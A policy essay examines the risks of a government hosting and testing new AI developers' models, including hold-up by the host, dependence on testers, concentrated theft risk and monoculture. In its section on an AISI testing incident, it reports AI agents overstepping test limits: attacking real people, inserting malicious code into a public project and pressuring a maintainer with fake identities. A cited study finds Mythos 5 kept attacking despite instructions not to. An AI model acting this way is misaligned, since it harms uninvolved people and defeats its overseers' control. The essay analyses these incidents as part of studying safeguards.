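Deferred rent would make the enclave affordable, but Alder would have to trust the host to keep the rate it had promised. Economists call this risk the hold-up problem. One party to an agreement spends money on something useful only within that agreement, and the other can then demand better terms because the spender would lose that money by leaving. The standard example is a power station built next to a coal mine. Once the station is running, its owner can't easily buy coal elsewhere, so the mine's owner can raise the price.

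Suppose Alder spends $12 million on fitting its work to the facility. It rewrites its training code so that reviewers can sign it, equips a shielded room in its own city and trains its staff in the host's procedures. This work is worth $20 million to Alder if the terms stay the same, and nothing anywhere else. Once Alder has spent the money, it would accept up to $20 million of worse terms before it left. If the host takes a share s of a gain G, Alder should spend the amount I only when

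(1 − s)G > I

With these figures, adapting is worthwhile for Alder only if it expects the host to take less than 40%. If it expects the host to take half, it would get back only $10 million of the $12 million it spends, so it would adapt as little as possible or stay out. Alder's fear that the host will break its word is enough to cause this, even if the host never does.

A ministry isn't trying to make a profit, so it may be less tempted than a mine owner to raise the price. But it has aims of its own, elections can replace its leaders, and the state can change the law as well as the contract. The American government can also usually end its contracts whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest.

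### What a host could change

A higher rent would probably be the mildest change. If the host charged 3% of Alder's $40 million revenue, Alder would pay $1.2 million a year. If a new minister raised the rate to 10%, it would pay another $2.8 million a year. Alder would accept the increase, because it would need more than four years to recover the $12 million cost of adapting to another site, and its model might need the enclave for only two.

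In a crisis, the host might want the computers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the US president require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other work. In a building the government owns, officials might only have to reassign the machines. Taking half of Alder's chips for a month in the middle of a training run would delay the launch by at least two weeks.

The government might also want to use the model. The host would already have the weights in its building and might hold part of the key. An intelligence agency could ask Alder to run the model on its files, perhaps using the testers' version, which has no safeguards. Alder would find it hard to refuse because it relies on the government to secure its weights.

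Officials may also try to choose a developer's customers. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can treat an informal request as an instruction.

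The most serious change would be the host refusing to let the weights leave. The cap on outbound data that prevents theft also prevents Alder from sending its own weights over the network, so Alder would need the host's consent to carry them away on an encrypted drive. The host could have a good reason to refuse, for example if testers had found that the model gave real help with a biological weapon. It could also delay its answer until Alder agreed to something else.

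A government that hosts a developer's weights can keep them from leaving by doing nothing. It can also restrict a developer that keeps its own weights, but officials then have to act, and the developer can challenge their decision. For example, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), American officials blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

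### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is evidence of how a government may treat a developer that refuses its terms, though it concerned procurement, not hosting. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

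In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

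Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and officials argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Those reasons justify ending the contract but not the label, which also threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors. A hosted developer would have most to fear from penalties that, like the label, go beyond the deal in dispute.

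Anthropic could resist because it had many other customers, expensive lawyers and control of its own development. Alder would be in a dispute with the owner of the building that held its only model. This is one case under one administration, so it is better evidence of what a government can do than of how often one would do it.

### Seventeen days without early access

Testing creates a milder dependence, because a developer can launch without a test. But a company that has planned its release around a free test has a problem if the tester loses access to new models, as AISI did in September 2026.

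On 24 September, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before AISI received them. The sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan reported that an unnamed British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

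When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to it. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back a model twice within a month. The second was Claude Opus 5.5, which went on general release on 22 September. AISI could presumably test a released model as an ordinary customer, but not the versions with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

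The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters sought confirmation. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Better evidence came a month later, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

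Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is more than three-quarters of the time SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. OpenAI could turn to CAISI, private testers or its own red team, but if AISI were Alder's only tester, Alder would have to delay its launch or release its model untested.

The interruption also weakens the idea that two governments' testers can substitute for each other. Britain pays for AISI, but the models AISI most wants to examine belong to American companies, and one request from Washington was apparently enough to stop those companies from sharing them. The request wouldn't have affected a British start-up's own model, but AISI would have had fewer recent models to compare it with.

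### CAISI's unsettled year

American developers that rely on CAISI have had to deal with frequent changes in its leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre got a new director in April who lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director.

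CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, Congress began to ask why, only weeks after CAISI and AISI had published their joint findings on Kimi K3. Without these reports, a newcomer like Alder can't see what CAISI has recently looked for in other companies' models, and a good result would bring Alder little public credit.

Who directs the centre is less certain, because the information comes from anonymous sources. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior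 Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some shift of control to the White House is likely, because the two stories rely on different kinds of source and both suggest it, though they don't describe exactly the same arrangement. The White House's only on-the-record statement described the president's wider AI plans and didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

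According to ABC News, critics of the change worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that a centre closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change to one because CAISI has stopped publishing.

Politico's sources said that Cairncross's office asked companies in September to hold models back from AISI. If that is true, and Cairncross also helps to run CAISI, one official would influence both which tester sees a model and what the American tester does with it. A developer that annoyed that official might be unable to get a government test from either.

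### Testers need developers too

AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. A tester that depends on voluntary access has a reason to soften its criticism, because a developer may respond to a damaging report by sending its next model late, without the unprotected versions, or not at all.

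A developer would rarely need to threaten this. Staff who want to see next year's models could soften a sentence, leave out a company's name, or agree to publish only after launch. For example, AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing could reflect caution about hacking details or the time it takes to write a report, so the date alone doesn't show that OpenAI influenced it.

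AISI's record suggests that its need for developers' goodwill hasn't stopped it from criticizing them. It published findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. But readers can't compare a tester's published reports with earlier drafts or with findings it shared only with the company, so published criticism is weak evidence about what the tester chose to omit.

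Private testers have the same problem, and often a financial interest too. The Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims about AI systems still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they choose. That is an overstatement, because AISI and CAISI also test AI systems, but even they need a company's permission to start.

Testers' dependence on developers' cooperation favours large developers. AISI would lose a lot if OpenAI stopped cooperating and almost nothing if Alder did. A tester could therefore be blunt with Alder, which improves the test, but gentle with Alder's biggest competitors. If it published both results, Alder could look worse than a competitor whose model was equally risky. Testers could limit this bias by fixing the format and publication date of every report before they see the model.

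### Making it possible to leave

Alder could protect itself by keeping its software running on ordinary commercial chips as well as on the host's machines, which might take two engineers at $300,000 a year each. If this cut moving costs from $12 million to $4 million, leaving would pay for itself about 17 months after the rent rise in the earlier example, instead of after more than four years. A host that knew this would have less reason to raise the rent.

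Portability has drawbacks beyond those salaries. Software that runs anywhere can't take full advantage of one site's hardware. The safest designs are also the hardest to leave. For example, little of the work a company did to fit RAND's stripped-down inference facility would be useful elsewhere. Alder also couldn't keep a spare copy of the weights on a commercial cloud, because a thief would steal that copy instead.

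An exit clause in the contract could require the host to release the weights on an encrypted drive within 30 days of Alder's request, with one person from each side present throughout. The host could refuse only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a test result above a stated danger level, and an independent panel would settle any dispute within a fixed time. The clause would also create a security risk, because an attacker could imitate a legitimate release, for example by bribing or threatening Alder's managers into requesting one.

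If Alder could move a dangerous model to an ordinary cloud account, the public would lose the protection it had paid for. The clause might therefore allow a move only to a site with the same security level. But if the government runs the only SL5 site, Alder would have nowhere else to take the model.

A second host would give it value, but at a high price. In the earlier example, one site shared by five tenants cost $1.15 billion. Two such sites for the same tenants would cost $2.05 billion, $50 million more than if each company had built its own. Two sites would save money only with six or more tenants. Competition between hosts is therefore hard to justify at SL5, where few models need hosting, and much easier to justify at SL3, where private companies can provide most of the protection.

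A second tester costs far less, because a developer can use two testers without a second building. Demand for private testers is also growing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If Alder already had a contract with an auditor, it could keep to its launch date when a government tester dropped out. But it would have to pay the auditor, who would lack the classified knowledge that makes some government tests worth having.

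### Limits on the state

The host could also promise never to seize a tenant's model or use it without permission. That promise would be weak unless the contract specified who may declare an emergency, how long it can last, what the government may do with the weights during that time and how much it must pay. These terms would leave the government less flexible. In a real attack, officials might have to wait for a signature or pay heavily for a model they needed that day.

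American courts sometimes hold the government to its contracts after Congress changes the law. During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court ruled that the government was liable for damages for breaking its promise. The ruling came seven years after the change and didn't restore the accounting treatment. If Alder had to wait that long for compensation, its model would be long obsolete and it would probably have closed.

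An agreed payment would protect Alder faster. If the contract set a payment of $50,000 for each day the host withheld Alder's weights or chips without a listed reason, a 30-day delay would cost the ministry $1.5 million. That might not deter a president in a crisis, but it would discourage ordinary bureaucratic delay, and Alder could use the money to pay its staff while it waited.

Multi-year funding protects tenants from a different danger, that the service will close or shrink because a legislature cuts one year's budget. A reserve covering two years' running costs would take $134 million to $310 million for the larger CAISI that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. But a reserve also makes a bad service harder to close. Congress could limit that risk by guaranteeing the money only for existing tenants and tests the centre had already agreed to do.

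### What the American bills would change

Establishing a tester in law could make it harder to abolish or redirect. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a wider draft that would also establish the centre by law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. These measures would protect the centre's existence better than its independence. Unless the law also fixed the director's term and limited the reasons for dismissal, a secretary could still replace a director within days, and those provisions would not require the centre to publish.

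Three stronger proposals followed late in the year. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
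| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval of each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to end testers' reliance on developers' goodwill, because its evaluators would work inside the company and test models before the company used them, even internally. The evaluators might grow too friendly with the staff they worked beside, but no developer could punish a blunt report by withholding its next model.

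Compulsory testing would make Alder dependent on a service that was previously only useful. If the law covered its model and the tester was busy, Alder would have to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a proposed testing requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. The paper came out in June, before CAISI's second director left and the reports about White House control appeared. A law could reduce the risk to newcomers by setting a deadline for the tester and letting a company use an approved private assessor if the government missed it.

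None of the three bills is law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) listed three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original version in July, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

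As described so far, the bills deal with testing and release. They don't set terms for a government that stores a company's weights, so Alder's rights as a tenant would still depend on its contract.

### Alder already has a landlord

Supporters of public hosting can reply that new developers already depend on cloud companies. Alder rents its computers, and a few companies dominate the cloud market. Google builds models that compete with Alder's, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company can raise its prices, give scarce chips to a bigger customer or close an account. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, which stayed offline for roughly a month. A ministry at least has no competing model to sell, and voters, courts and auditors can hold it to account.

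This is a good answer to anyone who compares public hosting with complete independence, which a company of forty people can't have, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of dependence are equal. Alder can copy its weights from one cloud to another in an afternoon, and several providers would like its business. A secure enclave is designed to make copying difficult and may have no competitor. A government host, unlike Amazon, can also pass laws, label a customer a security risk and take part in deciding whether the customer's model may go on sale.

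If Alder stayed out of the enclave and used a commercial data centre, the government could still exercise power over it through export rules or the Defense Production Act. But officials would have to do so openly, usually through an order that Alder could challenge in court.

The reply works best for the mixed arrangement, in which a private company or research centre hosts the weights and the government supplies only vetting, intelligence and testing. If the government withdrew its help after a quarrel, Alder would be less secure and might have to postpone a launch. But it would still have its model, computers and customers, and could keep working while it looked for other sources of help.

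## Does sharing create new weaknesses?

Even a host that kept every promise could lose all its tenants' models in a single break-in. Suppose five new developers, including Alder, each protect their own model and have a 20% chance of a theft over some period. Assume that a theft at one company makes a theft at another no more likely. A shared site has better defences and only a 5% chance of a break-in, but an intruder there would take all five models.

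For the separate companies, the arithmetic is:

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Chance of losing all five = 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

The shared site has a 5% chance of a theft, and any theft there would take all five models. Sharing therefore makes it much less likely that any model is stolen, but about 156 times more likely that all five are.

For the spread of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one theft matters more than the number of models stolen. If all five models could help someone make a biological weapon, a thief would need only one, and the other four would add little.

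The chance of losing all five matters more for sabotage and loss of service. If a saboteur corrupts Alder's model, Alder's customers can switch to one of the other four, but not if the saboteur wrecks the shared site. A fire or a long power cut there could have the same effect.

The shared site doesn't have to be very secure to reduce the spread of models. If its risk of theft is below 67%, at least one theft is less likely than with separate companies. If its risk is below 20%, fewer models are stolen on average. But to keep the chance of losing every model as low as it is with separate companies, the site's risk would have to be below 0.03%, which nobody could credibly promise.

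The 5% may be too low, because a shared site is a more attractive target. If it drew five serious attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the site's risk would rise to 23%, and it would lose slightly more models on average than the separate companies. Good separation between tenants lowers the risk of losing all five models. If each enclave had an independent 50% chance of stopping an intruder already inside the building, that risk would fall from 5% to about 0.16%.

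### When one flaw exposes everyone

The 0.03% figure depends on the thefts being independent, and they probably wouldn't be. Five start-ups may well rent from the same cloud company, use the same chips and install much of the same free software. Improvements in attackers' tools also raise the risk to everyone at once. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes AI progress as changing the risk for all organisations.

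Suppose there is some chance, c, of an event that exposes all five companies together, such as a flaw in a program they all use. The rest of each company's risk, q, stays independent, and its total risk is still 20%:

c + (1 − c)q = 0.2

| Chance of an event that exposes all five | At least one theft | All five stolen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
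| Shared site, for comparison | 5% | 5% |

The separate companies lose one model on average in all four cases, but the more risk they have in common, the more often the thefts happen together. Once the chance of the common event reaches 5%, separate sites no longer protect better against total loss. Above 5%, the shared site has both lower average losses and a lower chance of total loss, provided that its own 5% risk already accounts for the same flaw.

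A common supplier caused a series of failures at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Treating these as four independent failures would give a wrong estimate of the risk.

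### AISI's testing incident

A test centre also concentrates risk, because it works with several developers' strongest models and often switches off their safeguards. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network had also been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

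AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

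AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, which was common practice among testers. The agents had therefore not escaped from a sealed environment. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to complete in the intended way, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

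Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. About two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring of each test and tighter limits on internet access.

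AISI also told GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users whom the agent had contacted. It contacted other affected parties, published an account in August, and arranged an independent review by METR. Eastern Eye adds that AISI suspended further testing of Mythos and reported the incident to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Those two details are less certain because the article wrongly describes the 122 test runs as 122 different AI systems.

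Nobody stole a model, and AISI found and disclosed the problem itself. But the incident shows that a tester holding powerful models is a risk, even to people who have nothing to do with the test, and that a shared service can fail all its users at once. If Alder had needed a hacking test that August, it might have had to wait until October.

Better instructions alone would not have prevented the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*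 (2026) accordingly advises testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions, login details that expire quickly, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns.

The same study found this fault in six of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Even so, competing companies with separate buildings can produce models with similar faults.

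### How a host could make its tenants alike

A shared host could add to this similarity. Its staff would have to review every tenant's training software, and reviewing one program takes less work than reviewing ten, so they might approve only one. Any flaw in that program would then affect every tenant. If the same testers examined every model, the faults they didn't know how to find would go undetected in all of them. Developers who knew the tests would also train their models to pass them.

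Computer scientists call this problem monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Geer and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. Security software can create the same weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. An enclave that ran the same monitoring program for every tenant could fail in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues call for diverse suppliers where feasible, which would limit such failures.

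However, using different software doesn't guarantee independent failures. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

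Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. More developers may therefore bring little of the variety a government hopes for, and a common host could reduce it further.

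*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) identifies a different weakness. In its model, two employers choose from the same applicants. Each may do better by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, yet together they can end up with worse hires because they no longer judge applicants independently. This applies more directly to businesses that buy AI models than to companies that share a building, but it also suggests a risk for testing. If Alder, its customers and the government all relied on one excellent test, nobody would run a different test that, even if worse overall, might catch what the first one missed.

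The monoculture argument applies most strongly to the software that runs the site, because identical programs have identical flaws. It is weaker for the models, since two companies can use the same training program with different data and methods and get quite different results. None of these studies measured whether developers that share a host or a tester build more similar models.

Uniformity also has benefits. Birman and Schneider (2009) argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture can be a sensible defence if engineers add automatic variation, such as arranging each copy of a program differently in memory. An attack that works on one copy may then fail on the next. For a company as poorly protected as Alder, a well-managed standard system would probably be safer than a unique one.

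### Common tests and hidden ones

Common tests make results comparable. If Alder and its rivals each chose their own test, a customer couldn't tell whether a better score came from a safer model or an easier test. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, they ran it and other models on the same benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also published the margin of error for each result. Governments are also trying to make their methods more consistent. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a ten-member international network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July. A mistake in that guidance would spread to all ten members.

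Known tests are also easier to game, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only the best of 27 scores will look better than it should, even if all 27 versions are equally good.

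Giving each developer different hidden tests would make this harder, and for some subjects it could be cheap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models with a statistical method that estimates what each question reveals. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if the tester chose each one based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. A tester with a large secret collection could therefore ask Alder and its rivals different questions and still place them on one scale. It would need to retire the most revealing questions regularly, since the method would tend to choose them repeatedly.

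The same study gives a reason not to trust a list of tests just because it is long. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models across all eight benchmarks, so a ninth benchmark of the same kind might reveal very little.

Hacking ranges are much harder to replace than questions, and AISI couldn't build another Zero Energy for every applicant. It could use a common set of tasks for comparison, change the details of the network each time, and give its staff a few days to attack each model however they liked. Those days would produce results that are hard to compare, but they would be the best chance of finding a fault nobody had thought to test for.

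### Would free protection make developers careless?

People may take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost of an accident, which economists call moral hazard. The evidence from car insurance is mixed. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that insurance led to more road deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998, and that laws reducing drivers' liability for accidents raised deaths by about 6%. But *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) found no evidence of moral hazard in French car insurance records.

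Unlike insurance, an enclave doesn't compensate Alder for a theft, so a theft would still cost Alder $100 million. But the enclave does reduce what Alder gains from its own precautions. In the earlier example, Alder faced a 50% chance of theft and did best by spending $10.8 million. If a free enclave cut that chance to 5%, αvL would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, and Alder's best spending under the formula would be zero.

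The public would still be better off, since Alder's own spending would have reduced the risk only to 16%. But Alder might become careless about whatever the enclave doesn't cover. It might stop training its staff to recognise spies, or neglect the laptops that hold its source code. The host could make a few such precautions a condition of the tenancy, though it would then have to check that Alder takes them.

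Free testing could have a similar effect. A year after its first official test, Alder might decide not to hire a red team because AISI would be testing the next model anyway. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) analyses public evidence of how companies have responded to outside tests. Such evidence can show that a company fixed a fault, but would rarely show that it decided not to run an internal test. A government tester could reduce the problem by asking for the developer's own results before starting its tests.

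### Would buyers trust a tested model too much?

Financial ratings show that buyers can badly misjudge an outside assessment. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Many investors had relied on the ratings instead of examining the loans.

Weak checks can even attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a seal from the best-known certifier, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival certifier with somewhat stricter rules did better. For AI, a quick, easy test with an official name could be worse than no test, because it would appeal most to companies with the most to hide.

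Similar problems may already have affected AI suppliers. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes how outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model after breaches at other companies. It repeats an allegation, first reported by TechCrunch, that fake security credentials contributed to the breach of one supplier, LiteLLM.

AISI doesn't certify models as safe, but Alder's sales staff could still tell a hospital that AISI had tested their product. The hospital might then skip its own checks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes a lower bound on a model's capabilities, meaning the model can do at least what it did in the test. A buyer, however, is likely to assume the model can do no more than that.

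A short test can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff used the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. The Institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but that control should depend mainly on staged release and continued monitoring.

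There is no evidence yet on whether government help leads new AI developers to reduce their own efforts, or leads their customers to trust them too much, because no government has offered both weight security and safety testing. The first government to do so could start collecting this evidence cheaply. It could record what each developer spent on security before and after it joined. It could also show two groups of hospital purchasing managers the same description of a model, mention a government test to only one group, and compare how many further checks each group asked for.
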